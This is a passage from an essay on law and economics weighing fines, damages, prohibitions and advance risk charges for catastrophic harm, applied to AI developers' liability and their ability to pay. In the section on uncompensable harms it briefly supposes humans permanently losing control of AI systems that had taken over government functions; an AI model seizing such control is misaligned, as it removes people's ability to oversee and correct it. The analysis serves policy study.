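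The findings may be mixed partly because people respond differently to penalties. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid subjects in advance to do some work. Subjects who then failed to do it kept their pay but left a partner with extra work. In some versions, they also had to pay the partner either a small sum or an amount proportional to the extra work. On average, these payments did not change how much of the work subjects did, because subjects who tended to care about others did less when they could pay instead, while self-interested subjects did more. When the payment went to the experimenter, so that subjects could not see it as compensation, those who cared about others became more likely to do the work.

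This experiment is the best evidence that a fine can turn into a price, because the researchers designed it to rule out other explanations, including those that complicate the Haifa study. It also suggests that a price's effect depends on who faces it. The price weakened the motivation to behave well among people who would mostly have done so without it, and strengthened that motivation among the rest.

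### A fine or a tedious task

In all of these experiments, the penalty was money. Rizzolli and Tremewan compared a fine with an equally unpleasant nonmonetary punishment. They had 146 subjects in Vienna drag 96 sliders on a screen to the exact midpoint, then asked how much they would pay to avoid doing it again, which averaged €1.66. Each subject could then steal up to €5 from another. In one group, the punishment was to repeat the task. In the other, it was a fine equal to what the subject would have paid to avoid the task.

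Subjects also faced two procedures for deciding who was guilty. The severe one punished 90 percent of those who stole but also 50 percent of those who did not. The lenient one punished 50 percent of those who stole and 10 percent of those who did not. Under both, stealing raised the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so the two should equally deter a person indifferent to risk. The table shows the percentage of subjects who stole.

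| | No punishment | Lenient procedure | Severe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 66 | 57 | 56 |
| Task | 75 | 63 | 49 |

The two groups differed even when there was no punishment, so a fairer measure is the share of subjects who stole without punishment but stopped when they faced it. That share was 30 percent for the task with the severe procedure and 16 or 17 percent for each of the other three combinations. The evidence that the task worked better than the fine under the severe procedure is fairly weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen if the two were equally effective.

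Rizzolli and Tremewan think that a nonmonetary punishment and a severe procedure (one that leans towards conviction) both express stronger condemnation. Their results fit this explanation, but they inferred it from how often people stole. The nonmonetary punishment, a task, had little effect on the total amount stolen. Under the severe procedure, subjects who still stole when facing the task took the full €5, so the average theft across all subjects was €2.43, compared with €2.49 under a fine.

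Rizzolli and Tremewan point out that criminal procedure in modern democracies is overwhelmingly lenient, because most people consider it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. Under the lenient procedure in their experiment, the slider task deterred no more people than the fine. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that nonmonetary punishment would deter more people than an equally unpleasant fine in an ordinary criminal court. But prison is usually far more unpleasant than any fine an offender could pay, and it may carry a stigma that moving sliders does not.

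### From students to companies

*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* argues that companies are less sensitive to legal threats than the classic theory of deterrence predicts. Theorists have expected companies to respond well to such threats because they exist to make a profit and employ people to calculate costs. For the same reasons, a large company might seem more likely than a parent to treat a fine as a price. In interviews reported in *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, managers generally did not think about punishment when they made ethical choices at work. When they did, legal sanctions mattered to them for offences such as embezzlement and bribery, but not for corporate offences.

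If managers seldom calculate penalties, their views of right and wrong may matter more. Feldman and Teichman cite a 1996 study of corporate crime by the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson, which found that people considered an act more wrong when the sanction for it was larger. Heavier punishment might therefore deter managers partly by changing their moral views. But moral views could also determine the punishment, because legislatures tend to punish most severely what people already condemn. In a later book, Simpson argued that criminalising corporate misconduct often does not work as its supporters assume.

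Companies may treat a penalty as a price even when the law calls their conduct a crime, much as parents in Haifa did with a fine. Thomas and Diamantis (2022) argue that companies see criminal charges as an inconvenient economic uncertainty and criminal sanctions as a cost of doing business, and that the public has largely come to agree.

When an AI developer decides whether to release a dangerous model, any moral reluctance will come from its directors and employees. A prohibition may help those who object more than a charge would. An engineer has a stronger case against a release if it is illegal than if it costs the company money, and a company lawyer will find an illegal release harder to approve. This seems plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. They also involved very small stakes, and a difference of one point on a ten-point scale may disappear when a release is worth billions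 of dollars.

It also matters which developers respond, because a single reckless one could be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas Asnières-sur-Seine could be satisfied with a lower average number of late parents. Kornhauser and colleagues' results suggest that a price would most weaken the motives of developers who already care about the harm they might cause, which is a good reason not to put a price on catastrophic risk. But the self-interested subjects in that experiment responded to what they had to pay, and a self-interested developer will probably do the same, so a prohibition will stop it only if the punishment outweighs what it expects to gain.

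## What makes a harm impossible to compensate

If damages always left victims as well off as before, victims would have no reason to mind what injurers did, and the law could let injurers decide for themselves. In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) asked why the law does not permit everything and make people pay for the consequences. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked much the same question in "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Both answered, in part, that money cannot compensate for some harms. Money can fail to compensate for several reasons, and a remedy that addresses one may not address another.

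### Nozick's argument from fear

Nozick pictured each person's rights as a boundary, which others cross when they do something to him without his consent, such as hitting him or taking his car. He asked whether the law should forbid such crossings or allow them if those who cross fully compensate the victim. Full (or perfect) compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that allowing crossings with compensation is what Calabresi and Melamed called a liability rule. The idea is surprising in Nozick, who is better known for holding that nobody may override a person's rights for the greater good.

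A rule that permits harm on condition of full compensation effectively bans some harms. If nobody can pay enough to compensate for a killing, then nobody can meet the condition for being permitted to kill. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, stresses that this is a consequence of the rule and not an exception to it.

Nozick also gave reasons to forbid some acts that money could compensate for. One is that paying only full compensation leaves the whole gain with the person who acts. Posner imagines a jewel worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. If the thief could take it and pay full compensation, he would pay $1,000 and keep the $9,000 difference. If he had to buy it, the owner would probably hold out for a share. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, compares paying only full compensation to always insisting on the hardest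 possible bargain. Sobel replies that the law could require a larger payment, which would share the gain without forbidding anything.

Nozick's argument from fear is harder to answer this way. Suppose a man slips outside a house, breaks his arm and collects $2,000 in damages. A woman who hears about it might think $2,000 is well worth a broken arm. But if a stranger told her he might break her arm in the next month, and would pay her $2,000 if he did, she would spend the month jumping at noises behind her. She would not feel this way if the stranger had said he might take her car and pay for it.

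A law that permitted assaults on these terms would therefore frighten many people, most of whom would never be attacked. An attacker could compensate his own victim for the fear as well as the injury, but nobody would compensate everyone else for their fear. A court could not easily decide who should, because that fear comes from the law that permits attacks rather than from any particular attacker. Nozick concluded that the public has an interest in stopping such acts even when the victims receive full payment, and that the law punishes the acts for this reason.

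He was puzzled that people would feel this fear, since by assumption they would end up no worse off. He thought they felt it because they focused on one part of what would happen, such as the pain, and ignored the money that would follow. He admitted that the argument might not be very deep, because people who grew up among frequent, random assaults might get used to them, which would leave less reason to forbid them.

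People who fear a catastrophe such as human extinction fear a loss that nobody will compensate, so their fear needs no special explanation. They also suffer from that fear now, whether or not the catastrophe ever happens, and a law that charges only for catastrophes that occur leaves this suffering out.

The main objection to the argument is that it has no obvious limit. The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted to abolish the state, complained that if one person's fear of another's risky activities can justify force, it can justify any tyranny. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, considers a reply on Nozick's behalf that everybody has to act on probabilities. For example, a householder who faces an armed robber does not know that the gun is loaded. Warren is not persuaded, because he sees a difference in kind between starting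 an attack, as the robber does when he tries to enter the house, and merely making one more likely, as a group of known robbers might do by meeting for pizza. He also objects that Nozick would allow force against activities whose risks nobody knows.

Rothbard's complaint is a good reason not to ban things just because they frighten people. But Warren's alternative seems too narrow for catastrophic risk. Warren concedes in a footnote that a rule against aggressive acts would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. A developer that lost control of an AI system would be much more like a reckless scientist than a robber. To forbid the developer's conduct, the law would have to rely on a judgement about how likely the harm was.

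Other critics object to any rule that lets people cross someone's boundaries as long as they pay compensation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, payment may make up for the victim's loss of welfare, but it does not undo the wrong of using him without his consent. Nozick listed this among his reasons for limiting the rule. But this objection applies to a stolen car as much as to a killing, so it cannot explain why harms that money cannot make good should get special treatment.

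### Why Nozick would not forbid every risk

Nozick also rejected forbidding every boundary crossing to which the victim has not agreed beforehand. People would live in fear of punishment for accidents they had tried to avoid. They would also have to give up many useful activities because they often cannot ask for consent in advance, as Calabresi and Melamed pointed out about driving. Nozick noted that mines and trains may expose a passer-by to as much risk as being forced to play Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Society might allow the trains but forbid the game because only the trains are valuable enough.

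This leaves the question of how much risk is too much. Nozick considered a rule that an act violates someone's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds a fixed threshold. He could not say what the threshold should be. In the tradition he was working in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum harm from which to set one. The problem is worse for harms without a price. If a death counts as an infinite loss, any chance of causing one exceeds any threshold, and the law would have to forbid driving.

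Nozick was also torn about people who could not afford to pay for the harm they might do. It seems wrong to let them put others at risk, because their victims would go uncompensated. But most of them may never hurt anyone. A person with epilepsy might drive all his life without an accident, and a ban would leave him paying for taxis. Nozick proposed that the people made safer by such a ban should compensate him for the disadvantage it causes him.

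Nozick did not think that everyone who loses by a prohibition is owed compensation. If neighbours stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very risky process, he thought, they do not owe the manufacturer its lost profits. Handfield points out that Nozick had no theory of what counts as a disadvantage, and that his central idea seems to be that people are not disadvantaged by losing an unimportant or socially undesirable activity. A ban on releasing a dangerous AI model looks more like the manufacturer's case than the driver's, so a legislature that followed Nozick would probably owe the developer nothing.

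### Four ways compensation can fail

To say that a harm cannot be compensated may mean any of four things:

- No sum of money would leave the victim indifferent.
- The victim is dead and cannot receive the money.
- The sum is more than the injurer owns.
- No court survives to order the payment, or nobody survives to make it.

Cooter illustrates the first with three losses. When one motorist destroys another's car, a court can look up what a similar car costs, and the owner can buy one. This is difficult for an oil painting, because nothing else on the market is quite the same. It may be impossible for the death of a child. A grieving parent may feel that no amount of money could make up for the loss, and may not even be able to make sense of being indifferent between the child and a sum of money. Some scholars call the two incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

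The table adds two larger harms and applies all four reasons to each case.

| | No sum is enough | The victim is dead | The injurer cannot afford it | No court or payer is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed car | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Unique painting | Rarely | No | Sometimes | No |
| Death of a child | Yes, for many parents | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| $1 trillion cyberattack that kills nobody | No | No | Yes | No |
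| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The loss of the painting can usually be compensated, though its value is hard to determine. The owner would have sold it for some amount, which the court has to estimate. The court may guess too low, but a high enough award would still compensate him. Only an owner who would not have sold the painting at any price, perhaps because it is the last portrait of someone he loved, is in the same position as the parent.

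When a child is killed, the parents can receive money, but it does not make up for their loss, and the child cannot receive anything. Nozick suggested a partial solution to the problem that the dead cannot be paid, at least for adults. If the law requires a payment to a victim's estate, a person can sell the right to that payment while he is alive. If the payment is $10m and he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, a company might give him up to $100 for it. He then gets some benefit from the payment, but if he is killed, $100 is nowhere near full compensation.

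The cyberattack is in some ways the reverse of the child's death. If 100 million households each lost $10,000, money could compensate them for the loss, but almost no company could pay the $1 trillion total. A few companies have shares worth more than that, but the price would collapse once investors expected them to have to pay. This obstacle disappears if somebody richer also has to pay. According to Posner, early societies such as Anglo-Saxon England controlled crime largely through payments to victims, apparently with some success. This was possible partly because an offender's kin were also liable, so the law could set payments higher than he could afford alone. Today an insurer or the state might similarly pay what a company could not, up to a point.

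Extinction meets all four conditions, so removing one of them achieves little. Even an insurer with unlimited money could not pay the dead, and no court would be left to order payment. The last condition can also hold when people survive. If humans permanently lost control of AI systems that had taken over the functions of government, the victims might be alive and know what they had lost, but no court could enforce a judgment for them. Most disasters would be far less severe. After an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people, the courts would probably still be working, but the dead could not be paid, many of their relatives would not accept any sum as enough, and the damages would almost certainly bankrupt whoever was responsible.

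### Why a small risk of death has a price

Posner argued that no finite sum would persuade an average person to die on the spot, because he could not use the money. Yet the same person might ask for only a small premium to take a small risk of death. People take such risks every day. Workers in dangerous jobs, for instance, accept them for somewhat higher wages.

An example shows how the sum might grow with the risk. Suppose a man has $5m, money is worth nothing to him once he is dead, and the value of his life to him rises with the square root of his wealth, so that being four times as rich would double it. To accept an even chance of death, he needs his life to be worth twice as much if he survives. That takes $20m, four times his wealth, so he will demand $15m. To accept a 90% chance of death, he needs it to be worth ten times as much. That takes $500m, a hundred times his wealth, so he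 will demand $495m. If he is certain to die, no sum is enough, because he has no chance of living to enjoy it.

The last column shows how much a court would have to award for his death to give the person who put him at risk the same expected liability.

| Risk of death | Payment he would demand in advance | Damages for his death that match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10m |
| 1 in 10 | $1.2m | $12m |
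| 1 in 2 | $15m | $30m |
| 9 in 10 | $495m | $550m |
| Certain | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

A court that awards $10m for every death will therefore set about the right expected liability for small risks. A careless driver who exposes this man to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death faces an expected liability of $100, which is what the man would have asked for. But a gunman with a 90% chance of killing him faces an expected liability of only $9m, when the man would have demanded $495m. This is why Posner thought that tort law may be adequate for many small risks, such as those from negligent driving, but not for the large risks that violent criminals create. Damages that reflected those large risks would often be more than the offender could pay.

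Posner's argument depends on how large the risk is to each person. A small chance of extinction from AI is a small risk to everyone, so it doesn't belong with the violent crimes, even though the harm would be terrible. If a model has a 1 percent chance of killing everybody, the man in the example would demand about $102,000 to accept that risk, and damages of roughly $10m for each death would match that. He might well ask for more than he would for an ordinary risk, since his children would die too and nobody would be left to inherit his money, but he would probably still name a figure.

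Tort law fails for other reasons when a harm kills everyone. Damages of $10m for each of eight billion people would come to $80,000 trillion, which nobody could pay, and nobody would be alive to sue for it. These problems arise because tort law awards damages only after the harm. Nozick suggested that if death cannot be compensated, the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk, including those who turn out to be unharmed. That would avoid having to pay the dead, though somebody would have to estimate the risk and find the money.

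### Courts that put a figure on a life

Courts routinely award damages for deaths, including the deaths of children. One could object that if a legal system can put a figure on one child's life, it can put a figure on any number of lives, and that calling the loss priceless is just refusing to do so.

Cooter replied that these awards do not compensate anyone for the death, and that the term "compensatory damages" badly misleads people about their purpose, which is to deter people from exposing others to unreasonable risks. He thought juries were much better at judging what someone should have done than at judging what would make up for a death. For example, a jury may be confident that a driver should have made sure a child was wearing a seat belt, yet have no idea what sum would leave the parents as well off as if the child had lived. Cooter therefore started with the precaution people expect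 and calculated the damages that would make it worth taking.

This seems right about what the awards mean. Parents who receive $1m for a child's death do not usually think the money makes up for the death, and the court does not expect them to. But Cooter also concedes to the objectors that these damages do not compensate. If damages can persuade people to take care without compensating anyone, they can be useful even when no sum would satisfy the victims. A manufacturer that expects to pay $1m whenever its product kills a child has a reason to make the product safer, whatever the parents think of the money. Someone who wants to replace damages with a prohibition needs a further argument, for example that the injurer could not pay.

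### Taking away the gain

If awards for a death are meant to deter, the law can base them on the injurer's gain, as with any sanction, instead of the victim's loss. A price should equal perfect compensation, while a sanction has to exceed perfect disgorgement, the sum that cancels the injurer's gain. Cooter's reason is that a price leaves the injurer free to decide whether to go ahead, which a prohibition does not allow.

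For Posner's jewel, perfect compensation is $1,000 and perfect disgorgement is $10,000. A payment of $5,000 would leave the thief $5,000 better off, even though it is five times what the owner lost. Posner suggested about $11,000 for a thief who is always caught.

The same reasoning applies when the victim's loss has no price. Suppose a bus company saves $50,000 by skipping brake repairs, and a child dies as a result. Perhaps no sum could compensate the parents. But if the company had been certain to pay more than $50,000 for skipping the repairs, it would have lost money by skipping them. The law can set that amount without knowing what the child's life was worth.

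Fines based on the offender's gain have a considerable advantage in dealing with catastrophic risk. Suppose an AI developer expects to make an extra $500m by releasing a model without a safety test that the law requires. If it is certain to be fined $501m for the release, it will make more money by running the test. The fine would be the same whether the model might crash some servers or kill everyone, so nobody has to put a value on human extinction.

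But the fine has to be for the release itself. If the developer pays only when a catastrophe follows, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the payment must exceed $500bn to have the same effect. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody could collect the money. Cooter draws this distinction in a footnote, using the example of a firm that saves $100 by skipping a precaution. The firm's actual gain is $100, but if skipping the precaution adds only 1 in 10,000 to its chance of being held liable, damages have to reach $1m to cancel the gain it expected when it made the decision.

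The injurer's gain may also be hard to measure, even though it is finite. Cooter knew of no rule for calculating how much to punish malice, because a court cannot measure the satisfaction a man gets from breaking someone's nose. Posner would add a large margin to the penalty for theft in case the thief values what he took more than its owner does. AI developers have motives besides profit. Some may want to be first, and others may believe the world will be safer if they build a powerful system before a rival does. If such a motive is strong enough, a fine slightly larger than the profit from a release would not deter the developer.

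Finally, perfect disgorgement helps determine how much to punish, but not what to forbid. Forbidding the release of a model could itself lead to deaths, for instance if the model would have sped up medical research. Parents who would not give up a child for any sum still accept the risk of driving their children to the beach. Cooter observed that people in California seem to expect drivers to put children in seat belts, but not to leave them at home.

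## Why an unpayable price may fail to deter

Most victims of a cyberattack by AI agents would accept money for what they had lost, but the developer might not have enough to pay them. The prospect of paying also gives the developer less reason to prevent the attack, because it cannot lose more than it has. The argument for forbidding catastrophic risks instead of charging for them builds on this in five steps:

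1. A price guides a developer's conduct only if the developer expects to bear it.
2. A catastrophe caused by AI would do more damage than any developer could pay for.
3. Above the limit of what a developer can pay, its expected liability no longer rises with the harm.
4. Liability therefore gives developers no usable signal about the worst outcomes.
5. So the law should forbid the conduct that creates these risks, and punish it by means other than money.

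Liability deters developers less when they could not pay for the harm. But whether they could pay depends on the size of the catastrophe, and liability still gives them some reason to avoid one. Even if it gave them none, that would justify a ban only if charging developers before a catastrophe would fail and punishing them would work.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 loses everything whether he causes a $30,000 accident or a $100,000 one, so he treats the two alike. He may then take too little care, or take up an activity he should leave alone. For example, an electricity company with $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it has only $100m to lose.

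Suppose an AI developer has $50bn, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10tn of damage. The developer can reduce that chance to 0.5% by spending $1bn on a precaution. Expected harm would fall from $100bn to $50bn, so the precaution is worth $50bn to society. But under strict liability the developer can pay at most the $50bn it has, so its expected liability would fall only from $0.5bn to $0.25bn. If it cares only about the money it now has, it will not spend $1bn to save $0.25bn.

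The table shows what the same precaution is worth for accidents of different sizes.

| Damage if the accident happens | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $0.05bn | $0.05bn |
| $50bn | $0.25bn | $0.25bn |
| $200bn | $1bn | $0.25bn |
| $10tn | $50bn | $0.25bn |
| $100tn | $500bn | $0.25bn |

For accidents of up to $50bn, the developer values the precaution as much as society does. For larger accidents, the precaution's value to society keeps rising, but its value to the developer stays the same. The precaution is worth its cost to society for any accident larger than $200bn, but this developer won't buy it however large the accident would be.

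A developer with about $200bn to lose, rather than $10tn, would still buy the precaution, because halving a 1% chance of losing $200bn is worth $1bn.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence. If courts require the precaution, a developer that takes it will owe nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so the precaution removes all of its expected liability instead of half. The developer with $50bn would still save only $0.5bn, which is less than the precaution costs, but any developer with more than $100bn would save enough to justify taking it. One with $130bn would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. This favours what Cooter called a sanction, although the sanction here is still money.

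Limited assets can also make safety slightly cheaper for the injurer. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell credits T. Randolph Beard with the observation that money an injurer spends on care is money he might otherwise have had to pay to victims. A developer that spends $1bn on the precaution has $1bn less to lose in a catastrophe. At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the expected saving is $5m, which hardly changes the decision. Shavell points out that the effect matters less when accidents are less likely, so it adds little incentive to prevent rare catastrophes.

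Companies seem to respond to limits on what they can lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Cristian Trout reports that studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. Companies can also lower the limit on purpose, for instance by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

### What AI companies could pay

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also examined whether the leading AI developers could pay $20bn in damages. To avoid guessing what a catastrophe would cost, Trout chose roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Airlines and nuclear operators hold some of the largest policies, each worth a few billion dollars, and a company with several such policies might have $20bn of cover in total.

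Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Their main assets were software, know-how and staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and the staff could leave. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster or try to get out.

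Those start-ups have become much richer since then. Anthropic held $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments on 30 June 2026 (Dina, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). In November it offered shares to the public at $83 each, enough to raise about $68.5bn (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*). OpenAI had assets of just over $50bn at the end of 2025, nearly half of it in cash, and later raised $122bn (Zhao, *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), which raised $85.7bn when it went public in June.

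| Developer | Could it pay $20bn? Trout's view in 2025 | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably not, unless investors helped | $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments, June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Just over $50bn in total assets at the end of 2025, then $122bn raised |
| xAI | More likely than the other start-ups | Owned by SpaceX, which raised $85.7bn in June 2026 |

All three could probably now pay $20bn, but a catastrophe could cost far more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125bn of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June would just have covered the hurricane damage, but it would have needed more than 120 times as much to pay for the pandemic.

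Victims might not get all of that money either, because developers owe others a great deal. Anthropic has nearly $900bn in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). A single equipment lease will cost it about $125.2bn in rent over five years (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers and lenders would claim what they were owed alongside the victims.

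Insurance would not cover the shortfall. Anthropic warned investors that a severe enough AI incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1tn, less than a tenth of the pandemic's cost. Insurance can fall short for much smaller claims too. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that it did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement. Some of Anthropic's contracts with outside model evaluators set no limit on its liability for certain claims, but the company still cannot pay more than it can raise.

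No developer could pay for damage in the trillions, but the largest could now pay for a $20bn disaster, which most people would also call a catastrophe.

A legislature could raise the limit by making other companies pay. Friedman proposes that when one leading developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the others should cover the rest, with riskier companies paying a larger share. Suppose the rivals of the developer in the example could pay $1tn between them. If the developer took the $1bn precaution, its rivals would then save an expected $5bn, so they would have good reason to press for the precaution or even pay for it themselves.

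A developer might take less care if it expected its rivals to share the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make it use up its own money first, so that it has as much to lose as before and its rivals have a new reason to watch it. The scheme also depends on courts holding the first developer liable, since otherwise there is no bill to share. It raises the limit on what can be paid from one developer's assets to the whole industry's, but a $10tn catastrophe would still cost the industry no more than one that used up everything it had.

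### What a limited liability still discourages

In the table of accidents, the precaution's value to the developer stops rising at $0.25bn but does not fall to zero. A developer that fears bankruptcy still has a reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but not to limit damage beyond what it can pay.

A developer that can lose no more than its assets may choose the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose a developer with $50bn can build a model in either of two ways. The first design has a 1% chance of causing $60bn of damage, and the second has a 0.9% chance of causing $10tn. The expected harm is $0.6bn for the first and $90bn for the second. But either accident would bankrupt the developer, so its expected liability is $0.5bn for the first and $0.45bn for the second, and it will choose the second. It also will not pay for an emergency system that would reduce the damage from $10tn to $100bn,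 because it would be bankrupt either way.

However, Trout argues that if lesser catastrophes and human extinction tend to have the same causes, reducing the risk of the first should reduce the risk of the second. For example, a flaw that might let an AI agent shut down a power grid might also let it delete a customer's files. A developer that fixes the flaw to avoid claims from customers will also make the larger disaster less likely. This argument is good where small accidents come first, but much weaker for a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, since such a model might cause no harm until it caused an enormous amount.

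The example also assumes that a developer cares only about the money it has now. Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits, which matter a great deal for AI companies because their owners expect most of the profits to come later. Suppose the developer still has $50bn in the bank, but its shares are worth $1.4tn, roughly the valuation at which investors have bought shares in Anthropic. If a catastrophe destroyed the company, its owners would lose $1.4tn. Halving a 1% chance of that loss is worth $7bn to them, so they would want the company to spend $1bn on the precaution.

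The victims would not receive that $1.4tn, because the shares would be worthless by the time they sued. But the owners would still lose it, so a company that could compensate almost nobody may have a strong reason to be careful. This is probably the best objection to the claim that liability gives no usable signal. The owners' loss is still limited, though. They would refuse to spend $10bn on a precaution worth $50bn to society, and they would be indifferent between destroying the company with a $2tn accident and with a $10tn one.

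Fear of ruin can also make a developer less careful. Trout thinks start-ups probably worry more about falling behind their competitors than about a rare catastrophe. Suppose the precaution would delay a release, adding one percentage point to the chance that rivals drive the developer out of business. The developer would then be more likely to fail with the precaution than without it. Companies that rely on investors may be especially afraid of falling behind. OpenAI, for example, spent $34bn in 2025 and took in $13bn in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

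Trout concludes that other problems, such as the race between developers, probably matter at least as much as developers' inability to pay. One of Trout's arguments is that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not be expected to act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash in case of an accident. This seems right, but we would expect the same under the judgment-proof model. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, another $20bn at stake adds only $0.2bn to expected liability, which is little to a company that spends $34bn a year. The argument therefore does not show that the model is wrong about these companies.

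The people who run AI companies would presumably die in the worst catastrophes, along with their families, so they have a reason to be careful even without the law. But a chief executive who accepts a 1% risk to his own life for a chance to change the world also imposes that risk on eight billion other people, who have not agreed to it.

### From a weak price to a prohibition

Liability after the event therefore gives developers some reason to avoid the largest disasters, but too little. That alone does not justify forbidding the conduct and sending people to prison, because Shavell discussed several other remedies for the judgment-proof problem. The law can require injurers to carry liability insurance or own a minimum amount of assets, make a parent company or employer liable as well, or regulate safety directly. Criminal punishment came last on his list. He thought that each remedy had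 faults and that a combination would probably work best.

The weakness of a price is a reason to switch to a prohibition backed by nonmonetary punishment only if such punishment would work where payment does not. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, gives a reason to think it would. He argued, much as Posner did, that someone who cannot afford the payment needed to deter him may still fear prison.

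Unlike damages for a catastrophe, a fine for releasing a model without a required test only has to outweigh the developer's gain, so the developer may well be able to pay it. The law can therefore forbid the release and enforce the ban with a fine. But the fine should leave a margin for error. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, warns that an offender who gains $1,000 and is mistakenly fined $950 will make a profit of $50, even if he has done $1m of harm.

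Fines can fail to deter when the gain is very large and offenders often escape, because the fine needed is more than the offender can pay. Suppose the release would bring the developer $100bn and regulators would catch it one time in four. The fine would have to exceed $400bn to deter the developer, but the state could collect only $150bn, even by taking both the gain and the developer's original $50bn. The expected fine would be $37.5bn, far less than the gain. The threat of prison might deter the executives who make the decision, if they think a conviction is likely enough to worry about.

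Prison also has a maximum penalty. If the law imposes it only after a catastrophe, an executive who faces life in prison for a disaster that kills a thousand people faces nothing worse for one that kills a million, so replacing damages with prison would not give a developer more reason to avoid the larger disaster. After the worst disasters, there may be nobody left to punish the executive. Penalizing the dangerous release itself would help more, because officials could then make the penalty heavier for more dangerous releases before anyone was hurt.

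A charge can also apply to the release itself, before any harm occurs, so the argument for prohibition also depends on the assumption that no such charge would work. Shavell gives the example of an act with a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. Charging people $100 each time they do it, whether or not harm follows, gives them the same incentive as charging them $1,000 each time it causes harm, but they need only $100 to pay.

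The difference is very large for rare catastrophes. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10tn of damage, the charge would be $1bn. A developer with $50bn could easily pay that, but it could pay only 0.5% of the damages. For the model in the original example, with its 1% chance, the charge would be $100bn without the precaution and $50bn with it. The precaution and the lower charge would together cost $51bn, more than the developer has, so it would have to persuade investors that the release was worth more than that or cancel the release.

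Such a charge could therefore give the developer a strong reason to take the precaution, and could stop the release altogether if nobody thought it worth the cost. But as Shavell points out, officials need to know more to set a charge beforehand than a court does to set damages after an accident. The court only has to measure the harm that occurred, while officials have to estimate both the size of a harm that has not happened and the chance that it will. If their estimate of that chance is too low by a factor of a hundred, the charge will be too low by the same factor, even if the developer can pay all of it.

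## Charging for a risk before the harm occurs

Someone who would not sell their life for any sum may still accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death for $100. Defenders of prices can argue that a developer can likewise pay for the risk of a catastrophe while the potential victims are alive and the courts are open, even if nobody could pay for the catastrophe itself. This payment, called a risk charge, is due whether or not harm follows. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that developers do not now pay for the public's fear of a catastrophe, a cost that a risk charge can also cover.

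Economists have reasonable ways of working out what a given risk is worth, but its size is much harder to establish.

### Cooter's risk-equivalent method

Cooter bases damages for a death on the care that people already expect of one another. His formula is L = B/p, where L is the liability, B is the cost of the precaution and p is the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of harm.

Suppose social norms require people to spend $100 on a precaution that reduces a child's chance of accidental death by 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. L, the damages for a death, is then $100/0.0001, or $1m. A soft-drink company that expects to pay $1m whenever an exploding bottle kills a child will spend up to $100 on quality control to reduce the risk by the same amount. Cooter called this the risk-equivalent method because it equates money with a risk rather than a life. Parents who would refuse $1m for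 their child's life might still agree that $100 is the right amount to spend on the precaution.

Cooter used the method to set damages after an accident, but it can also set a charge in advance. If a death is valued at $1m, anyone who exposes a child to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would pay $100 at the time of the exposure.

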